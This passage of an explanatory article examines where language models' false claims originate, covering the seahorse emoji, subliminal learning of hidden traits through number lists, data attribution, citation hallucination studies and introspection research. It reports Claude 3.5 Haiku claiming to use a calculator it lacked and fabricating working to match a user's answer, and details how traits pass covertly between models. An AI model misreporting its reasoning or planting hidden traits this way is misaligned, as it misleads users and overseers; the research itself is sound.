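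Models from competing companies make the same mistake, but this doesn't settle whether they generalised or copied, because the companies train on much of the same public web and their models could all have copied the same posts. Both explanations can also be true. People may have worked out from the other animal emojis that there ought to be a seahorse, remembered it as a picture they had seen, and written about it online, where models learned it as a fact.

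In July 2026, *Long time no sea* (Sephton, 2026) reported a seahorse among the built-in pictures of the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F, a 1988 Japanese word processor whose manual calls these pictures emoji. The seahorse takes the dragon's place among the zodiac animals, and its Japanese name means "the dragon's lost child". Sephton suggests, not very seriously, that people who remember a seahorse emoji may have used this machine.

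Emojipedia doubts that the discovery explains the shared memory, since few people would have used such an obscure device. It is even less likely to explain why the models claimed that the emoji was in Unicode or on current phones, which is still false. But the discovery shows how hard it is to rule out a source, because until 2026 anyone listing the early emoji sets would have concluded that none contained a seahorse.

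### Why the internal analysis can't decide

The logit lens is applied to a trained model, and its output would be the same under both explanations. Whether the model learned about the emoji from Reddit or generalised from dolphins and octopuses, it would still combine "seahorse" with "emoji" when trying to produce one. It might do so even if it had learned that the emoji didn't exist. A model asked for an emoji of Mount Kilimanjaro could also combine "Kilimanjaro" with "emoji", without making any claim about what Unicode contains. The logit lens output is therefore weak evidence about the model's answer that the seahorse emoji exists, and no evidence about where that answer came from.

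Researchers could test this without access to the training data by prompting models about other familiar sea animals that have no emoji, such as the stingray. If models often produced false claims that these emoji exist, although hardly anyone online made such claims, that would support generalisation. If the error occurred only with the seahorse, copying would look more likely.

Retraining would be a more direct test, but it requires a model whose training data has all been released. Willison notes that Ai2 released all of Olmo 3's training data, along with its training process and intermediate versions. Researchers would first have to check that Olmo 3 produces the claim. They would then search its pretraining and post-training text for any mention of a seahorse emoji, including paraphrases and posts in other languages, and train new versions on altered text. The table shows the answer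 expected from each version.

| Training text | If models copied the claim | If models generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes |
| Without posts claiming there is a seahorse emoji | Mostly no | Yes |
| With those posts, but without text about other sea animals' emoji | Yes | Yes less often |

Researchers would need to handle posts that deny the emoji exists separately from posts that claim it does. If they removed both together, the two effects could cancel out, and the model might still answer yes, but for a different reason. They should also train another version with a similar amount of unrelated text about emoji removed. They would have to train each version several times and ask it the question enough times to measure changes in how often it answers yes.

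The third version is the hardest to make because people use the dolphin and fish emoji in millions of messages that aren't about emoji. Even a model trained without any of them could still generalise from land animal emoji. The second version would be more practical and would answer most of the question. If the model still answered yes after the posts were removed, copying would be unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the search had missed many of them. If it no longer answered yes, the sea animal emoji alone would not be enough to produce the false belief.

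Nobody is known to have done this for the seahorse emoji. Training a large model several times is expensive, and a small model might not make the claim at all. Repeating only the later part of training from an intermediate version of Olmo 3 would cost less, but that version might already have learned the claim.

### Do models still do it in 2026?

At least some language models no longer claim that a seahorse emoji exists. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, five models all answered that there isn't one. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in early 2026, listed the sea animals that do have an emoji before adding that the seahorse isn't among them. This is informal evidence from a single round of answers. It doesn't show how often these models would still get the question wrong, or what they would do if a user simply told them to type the emoji.

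Other accounts from 2026 are harder to interpret. In March, Spicker wrote that models almost never say the emoji doesn't exist, but he names GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 and reports no new test. Emojipedia's July article describes the chatbots' breakdowns in the past tense, but its opening lines say they still insist that the emoji exists. No systematic results are available for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

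It is also unclear why some models now answer correctly. Newer training text probably includes many articles from late 2025, such as heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, stating that the emoji never existed. Developers may have added the question to post-training after it became famous. Reinforcement learning might also help, even if no training example mentions seahorses, because it trains a model on its own attempts, including those in which it promises one emoji and produces another. Some assistants look the answer up. In Opper's panel, Sonar Pro cited Emojipedia and Unicode's technical documents.

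Developers could separate these causes by asking the question with web search off, then asking the base model and versions saved during post-training. No developer is known to have published such a comparison. A correct answer from a 2026 model doesn't prove that anything changed, since o3 was already giving one in 2025.

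## Training data that changes an answer without stating it

To test where the seahorse belief came from, researchers would remove text that mentions emoji, which they could find with a search. In other experiments, researchers have changed a model's answers using training data that never states those answers. In one of these experiments, the data consisted only of numbers.

### A city known only by its distances

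Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, investigated whether a model could combine hints from different training documents to recover a fact that developers had deleted from the training data. They invented labels such as "City 50337" for five real cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short documents per city, each giving the distance or compass direction between the labelled city and a known one. For example, one document gives the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. They left out known cities within 2,000 km of the labelled city, so that a model couldn't just name a neighbour, and added noise to the distances.

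One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, narrows the location to at most two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to identify the right one. When the researchers asked which city the label stood for, with no distances in the prompt, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When the models were asked to pick a common food in the city, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. Both results were well above a baseline that measured how often the models gave the same answers for the wrong labels.

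GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the city during training, rather than recalling memorised distances when asked. However, they didn't let the model write out any reasoning in the prompt version.

In another task, each document recorded one flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that answer a higher probability. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. No single flip reveals the bias, so the effect of leaving out any one document would be close to zero.

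Models could often write down a simple function such as x + 14 after training on its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complex functions. When the data came from a random mixture of two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

The failures on the city task are also relevant to fabricated facts. If a model answered that City 50337 was Brussels, it would be stating a falsehood based on roughly accurate documents, none of which contains it.

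A search of this training data for "City 50337 is Paris" would find nothing. But a search for "City 50337" would return every relevant distance, and a person with a map could use them to work out that the city is Paris. The mixture of two functions is harder to trace because there is no name to search for.

Later researchers found similar effects with a model's descriptions of itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models trained only to choose the riskier of two options described themselves as risky when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which models learned more from a source when other training examples agreed with it. A document can therefore influence a model by changing how much the model learns from another document.

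### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. They used one model, the teacher, to write training data for another, the student. Developers often use this method, called distillation, usually to pass some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one.

In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction,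 on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

In Willison's example in *Subliminal Learning*, the teacher continues the list 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. GPT-4.1's stated favourite animal changes from the dolphin to the owl after training on such lists. The only rates available here are second-hand, from a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. It reports that students mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%.

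Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's preferences, so later researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measures every effect against such controls. It also describes a check by Cloud and colleagues, who shuffled the numbers across all of the teacher's replies, destroying their order and their connection to the prompts. The effect in GPT-4.1 nano shrank sharply, so they concluded that it depended on the structure of the sequences and not on particular numbers.

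A tool like OLMoTrace would be misleading here. If the student wrote "My favourite animal is the owl", a search of all its training text might well find web pages containing those words. But those pages were already in the training data when the model preferred dolphins, so they don't explain the change. The search would miss the lists of numbers that explain it.

### One step in the teacher's direction

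Cloud and colleagues had little success when the teacher and student began from different parameters. They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start helps. Suppose learning to love owls changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. This will usually change its outputs on number prompts slightly as well. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the theorem using J, a table of how much each of those outputs changes when each parameter changes:

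change in the teacher's number outputs ≈ J × Δ

The student starts from the parameters the teacher had before the change. One small training step that brings its number outputs closer to the teacher's is proportional to:

student's first step ∝ Jᵀ × J × Δ

The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns. Multiplying the student's step by Δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction. The result is the squared length of J × Δ, which can't be negative and is zero only if the change that made the teacher prefer owls didn't affect its numbers. If that change was a small step in the direction that most quickly increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's preference rises a little too.

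For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. The student trains only to match that output. Since *a* and *b* affect the output equally, training raises both to 0.5, and the student gets half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's preference depended instead on a third parameter that didn't affect the numbers, the same training would leave the preference unchanged.

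The theorem covers only the first step, and Zhang and Chen point out that it doesn't guarantee later steps will go in the same direction, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas a system prompt changes only its instructions. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers, a case the theorem fits better.

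Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first training step in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher trained on digits. The student, with the same starting parameters, trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for chance.

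At 78% of the steps, training moved the student slightly towards recognising digits. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem can operate throughout training, although a small digit classifier is very different from a language model.

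### Does the student need the same starting point?

Tang and colleagues tried many teacher-student pairs of small, openly available models. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
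| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was statistically significant in every row, so a shared start isn't necessary. But it makes a large difference, particularly in Pythia, where the strongest transfers between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is enough for some movement towards the teacher.

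### What the numbers carry

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also applies when the teacher's preference comes from a system prompt. The researchers recorded the teacher model's internal activity with and without the instruction to love an animal. The average difference is a steering vector, a list of values that imitates the instruction's effect when added to the model's activity. During training on the numbers the teacher wrote, a student's activity shifted in a similar direction. This barely happened in students trained on neutral numbers. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

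The same account predicts some failures to learn a preference. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make the model favour those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector had a correlation of 0.75 with how much the student learned. But Tang and colleagues found no such relationship in Pythia once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

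Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect weakened when there were too few or too many additional parameters, and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

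Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all of a small Pythia model's parameters, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA. The sensitivity to prompts is harder to dismiss. It means a user and an investigator could ask the same fine-tuned model the same question and get different answers because one of them left out the system prompt.

It is also unclear which part of the data carries the preference. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Leaving these positions out of training largely removed the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026)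 proposes that the teacher works essentially like a random network, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. The Pythia results count against this as a general explanation.

If the preference lies in a few positions, someone looking for its source could find them with a good enough method, but if it lies in the frequencies of the numbers, no particular list is responsible.

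### Can attribution methods find the responsible numbers?

Influence functions compare gradients and don't require the data to resemble the answer, so in principle they could identify the lists. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with three animals each. They scored every list and each of its tokens by estimated influence on answers naming the animal. They then trained new students on only the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring data and asked each student 200 times for its favourite animal.

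The most accurate method, EK-FAC, is a refinement of the K-FAC approximation. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, the 30% of lists ranked highest by its scores were enough to reproduce the full effect, as were the top 10% of tokens. For the same model and elephants, the scores separated influential data from the rest much less clearly.

Weckbecker and colleagues compared the settings by measuring the gap between students trained on the top and bottom tenths of the data, as a share of the full effect. When EK-FAC scored individual tokens, the gap ranged from 0.25 to 1.30. When it scored whole lists, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Two simpler methods, based on how closely gradients align, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. The researchers found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and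 failed in another.

Divergence tokens were a better guide in most cases when the researchers selected individual tokens. But finding them requires additional teacher models that prefer other animals, which an investigator would rarely have.

Even the successes depended on favourable conditions. The researchers knew which trait to ask about and knew that the dataset they searched had caused it. They could also confirm a ranking by retraining the student, which is practical for a few thousand short lists but not for a model's pretraining text. Without retraining, an investigator would have only a top-ranked list of numbers, with nothing in it to suggest a connection to dogs.

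An investigator who can't find the responsible examples may still find out what they transmitted. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the acquired trait from the change in the student's parameters, without access to the training data. It also mentions an earlier method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would account for the data. The acquired trait may not be the one the teacher had, however, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training also systematically passes on related traits.

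### Causes outside the training text

Blank and colleagues note that the effect occurs with computer code and written-out reasoning as well as number lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested ordinary prose by training a student on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of text unrelated to the teacher's favourite animal. Even after strict filtering, two of five preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not at all. The study couldn't entirely rule out slight differences in meaning between these paraphrases and neutral ones.

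In some forms of training, the signal isn't in any text. Tang and colleagues had student models write their own continuations of web documents, then trained them to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the researchers had removed references to bears from the text. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of animal names that never appeared in the text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a trait can also pass through a judge's scores alone. The student writes several attempts, a judge model ranks them, and training favours the higher-ranked ones. A complete archive of the training text wouldn't include the teacher's probabilities or the judge's scores.

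The cause can also lie in the training of an earlier model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains in which each model learns from the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly in later ones. Someone studying the last model would need data from earlier training runs, which a different developer may have carried out.

### Do ordinary fabricated facts arise this way?

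Ravichander and colleagues found no match in the training data for 45 of the package names that OLMo invented. The number experiments show that this failed search can't rule out hidden documents as the cause, since a search of the number lists for "owl" would fail too, but they don't show that hidden documents caused those names. Finding no matching source is evidence that a model didn't copy a claim, but some identifiable part of the data may still have caused it.

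Both experiments show that this effect is possible, but nobody has traced an ordinary fabricated fact to data of this kind. Researchers designed them to produce the effect by fine-tuning models on thousands of similar examples that all pushed in one direction. Pretraining text is far more varied. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that its irrelevant documents could make such inferences harder, but that its diversity could also help.

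Cloud and colleagues studied traits such as a favourite animal, which isn't a fact about the world. According to a Nature Asia notice about their *Nature* paper, they consider these traits simplistic and call for research on more complex ones. If Blank and colleagues are right, a student mainly acquires traits that a single steering vector can reproduce. A general readiness to guess might be such a trait, but the claim that Michael Batkin plays pickleball probably isn't, because it would have to affect only answers about him. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a teacher on a false fact about an invented person, training a student on number lists the teacher generates, and asking the student about that person.

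Inference from scattered evidence is a more plausible origin for ordinary errors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that one mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. A model that learns new facts in fine-tuning associates concepts that occur together, whether or not one is a reason for the other. As an invented example, suppose the training text describes twenty people who all live in Leeds, speak English and play pickleball. A model that then learns only that Batkin lives in Leeds might conclude that he speaks English, which is a reasonable inference, and that he plays pickleball, which isn't. The descriptions of the other twenty people would cause both answers without mentioning Batkin.

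Huang and colleagues found this pattern in five language models. It resembles the word associations that *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* reports for ordinary prompts, but they too taught the models new facts through fine-tuning. Their results make it more likely that some everyday errors come from associations between true statements, but don't show how many do.

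## What a model says about where its answers came from

People who can't retrain a model or search its training data can still ask it how it arrived at an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanations with its internal activity. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced the output, showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing.

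The claim about the calculator is itself a fabricated fact, though about the model rather than the outside world. People who write solutions to such problems often mention a calculator, so the claim may have been a likely continuation regardless of what the model had computed.

In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user wrote that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated this first. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to reach the new answer. The true cosine is about 0.76, so the invented value was close enough to look plausible.

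A model's stated reasoning is sometimes accurate. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did take the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change its final answer. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method can miss computations. For example, the cosine of a randomly chosen angle tends to be close to 1 or −1, and the model might have used this to favour certain digits without this appearing in the graph. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the user's number.

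### Why a model can't look up its sources

A model asked about its sources is in the same position as one asked about cosines. Ordinary training doesn't give it a record of which document each fact came from. The training text contains many references, but they record what human authors had read.

A model can still give a reference that supports its answer, even if the answer came from somewhere else. If asked where it learned how transformers work, it might name the 2017 paper that introduced them. Many pages about transformers mention that paper, so the model could easily produce the title even if it had learned the details from lecture notes.

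For less famous subjects, a model may assemble a reference from parts. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe this as combining real authors' names, plausible titles and well-known journals or conferences. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which tries to trace such errors to individual neurons, points out that different parts of the same reference can be wrong for different reasons.

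### References produced from memory

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without web search for references in four academic fields, then looked up nearly 70,000 results in three databases. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled a real paper, weighting the title at 60% and the authors and year at 20% each. The main results count references that score below 80 as hallucinated. The table shows six of the models, with a second column for a threshold of 65.

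| Model, without search | Hallucinated (threshold 80) | Hallucinated (threshold 65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the lower threshold reduces the share from 42% to 17%. The difference is mostly real papers with some wrong details. When a model with web search checked 75 references from between the two thresholds, it judged 71 to be genuine. The last column is therefore a better estimate of how often models cite papers that don't exist. It may still be slightly too high, because the same check found 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated to be real.

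Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones, since only 6% of the failed references had no detectable resemblance to a real publication. But another 31% had resemblance scores between 50 and 64, which is weak evidence that a model was recalling a particular paper. Titles in one field share much of their vocabulary, so an invented title about concrete beams would resemble some real title by chance. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a study that classed 66% of 100 hallucinated references in papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference as total fabrications.

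With the stricter threshold, the rate was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that models do better in fields with more literature in their training data. Every model also did worse when asked for recent papers than when asked for foundational ones. The published averages for those two groups, 74.1% and 55.0%, are both well above the overall 42%, so they can't be based on the same set of references as the overall figure.

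Models repeated real references more consistently than invented ones. References that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Most invented references therefore change from one attempt to the next, as a model's guesses at a birthday do.

Xu and colleagues found a much wider range. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and counted a reference as invented if no real title matched it closely. The share of invented references was 14% for the best model and 95% for the worst.

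The same researchers examined 56,381 published papers from AI and computer security conferences and confirmed by hand that 604 (1.07%) contained at least one invalid reference. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. People also made up or garbled references before chatbots existed, so language models can't be responsible for all of these errors.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear as references in Google Scholar. Papers that cite an invented reference can thus become a source for it, as papers did for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A later model that learned the reference from such papers would be copying an earlier model's invention.

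### Links from models that search

A model connected to a search engine can copy a web address from the results instead of producing one from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the share of cited addresses generated from memory ranged from less than 1% to 5%, depending on the platform. It found hallucinations both among these addresses and among those the models had selected from search results.

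*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited links work. A link counted as hallucinated if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. If the archive had a copy, the study treated the page as real but now offline. The table shows five of the ten systems in the main comparison. A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report.

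| System with search | Links that don't work | Links that probably never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the simpler systems. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't check this.

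The archive had no copy of any dead link from GPT-4o search preview or three other OpenAI models. This would make sense if the models had produced those addresses without taking them from search results. But the archive doesn't save every page, so some links to real pages were probably counted as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but this error would make the rates too high.

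They also tested three models on questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links, including pages that had once existed, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share was 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. In a further test, they gave the models a tool for checking links, and the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the rates for models without search, because a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and neither method checks for that. The tests by Naser and by Rao and colleagues also don't include the newest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

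### Training a model to name its documents

A developer could give a model the missing information by labelling the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They generated 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people, such as their employer or place of birth, and stated each fact in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each surname in it, so "bro-goo-aus-joh" identified a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

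The researchers trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers, then on questions about half of them. Each answer in the question training was followed by the identifier of the document that stated it. The test questions were about the other half, so the model had to connect answers to identifiers without having practised this for those documents.

The model did best when the identifier followed every sentence. It answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers. With identifiers made of random digits, the share ranked correctly fell to 39.8%. The surnames might have made the task too easy, but when two questions were about people with the same surname, the model's top ten documents for each hardly overlapped.

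Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to each fact. To make a single identifier at the end work reasonably well, the researchers had to train the model to write out the rest of the document before giving the identifier, and to include several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the identifier after every sentence increased the training text by about 80%.

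A success rate of nearly half is impressive with 100,000 documents to choose from, but the researchers measured it only for correct answers, so it provides little evidence about fabricated facts. They also restricted the model to identifiers that existed in the training data, so it would have named a real document even if it had invented someone's employer. And since each fact occurred only once, the document that supported an answer was also its most likely cause, which often isn't true of web text.

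*Cite Pretrain* (2025) also aims to have models cite their training data without a search. Mo and colleagues trained models to name one of five datasets. They decided against labelling single examples, which they considered too expensive, and argued that a model's behaviour usually comes from whole datasets. But someone trying to trace a false claim about a hospital would learn from a dataset label only which large body of text to suspect.

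### Did it come from the prompt or from the weights?

An easier question is whether an answer came from text in the prompt or from the model's parameters. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) built a probe, a simple classifier that predicts this from the model's internal activity as it answers. They tested it on three openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

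To create examples where the source of the answer was known, the researchers took Wikipedia passages and checked which names each model could supply without the passage. They removed those names, so that the model had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't supply, so that the model had to read them. The best probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the words of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

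The probe also worked on two other sets of questions, with accuracy between 94% and 99.9%. This test alone would be unconvincing, because all the questions in one set came with a passage and none in the other did. So the researchers also paired questions the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. It did worse when the irrelevant passage contained the right answer. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex one did little better than chance.

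A company can use the probe to detect when its chatbot has ignored a document it was supposed to use. In some conditions, answers from the wrong source were up to 70% more likely to be wrong. But the label "the weights" covers everything the model learned in training, so it doesn't identify a specific source as a document's name would. A fabricated fact is by definition absent from the prompt, so the probe could at best confirm that the claim came from somewhere else. The probe's training examples also had no category for guesses. If a model guessed that Michael Batkin's sport was pickleball, the probe would still classify the answer as either read from the prompt or remembered from training.

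A model's own account of where its answer came from may also have some basis in its internal activity. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models a one-sentence document and asked them a simple factual question. The models were instructed to trust relevant documents, so if the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then asked the models whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge.

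As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. After the model answered, but before asking it about its source, the researchers removed the stored results for the document or replaced them with those for a different document. The model's report about its source never changed. They then left the document's results in place and replaced those for the question and answer with results from a run that had the same question and answer, word for word, but a different document. In every case, the model's report matched the other run.

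This is strong evidence that the models' reports depended on results stored while answering, and not just on rereading the document or judging which source seemed likely. It doesn't show that such reports are generally accurate, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the unaltered model gave the expected answer and report. They also can't tell whether the stored results reflect that a useful document was present or that the model used it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" reports the document as its source, although it would have answered "Paris" anyway.

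### What models can report about their internal activity

Research on introspection tests whether models can detect other things about their own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a known pattern to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. For example, he recorded the activity for text in capital letters, subtracted the activity for a comparison text, and added the difference while the model was answering an unrelated question about its state. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often.

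Adding a pattern for a concept can steer a model into writing about that concept without the model detecting anything. The grading instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore require the model to say it notices an injected thought before or as it names the concept. A reply that denies noticing anything and then names the right word doesn't count.

What a model reports about its own processing can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. The model normally denied that anything had happened and reported only 0.3% of the injections, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection inside the model that weakened in its final layers. When the researchers added a document to the prompt arguing that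 AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of the injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

So a model's denial doesn't prove that the information is missing. The reports were also far from precise. When the researchers added one of nine concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one it was.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can report where it learned something. The injected concepts and stored results were present in the model's activity during the conversation, but its training documents were not. Models trained only to choose risky options have described themselves as risky, so a model can sometimes describe an effect of its training. That is different from naming the examples that caused the effect.

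Introspection might be more useful for recognising guesses. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma that helped predict whether an answer would be wrong. A model that could report such a signal might flag dates or titles that had no good basis. To test this, researchers would need questions whose answers they knew the model hadn't learned.

### Which explanations a reader can rely on

A page the reader can open is the best evidence for a claim, because the reader can judge it without trusting the model. A working link shows only that the page exists, so the reader still has to check that it states the claim. Even if it does, the model may not have gotten its answer there. Khalifa and colleagues note that a model given retrieved documents isn't guaranteed to rely on them.

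A measured internal signal is better evidence of how the model produced an answer than the model's own explanation, especially when researchers have altered the signal and seen the answer change. But it only helps with a narrow question, such as whether a name was familiar to the model or whether the answer came from the prompt. Most readers also can't measure it themselves, and a probe built for one model must be retrained to work on another.

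A model's statement about its own sources is useful mainly as a lead. If a model cites a local newspaper article about Michael Batkin as its source, a reader can look for the article. An article that describes him playing pickleball is good evidence that he plays, but the model may never have trained on it. If nobody can find the article, the model may have fabricated it when asked for its source.

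## A false claim about a real person and the legal right to know its source

Someone who reads a false claim in a chatbot's answer usually has to look for its source on their own. In Europe, the person the claim is about can also demand information from the company behind the chatbot under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, shows how far that right extends.

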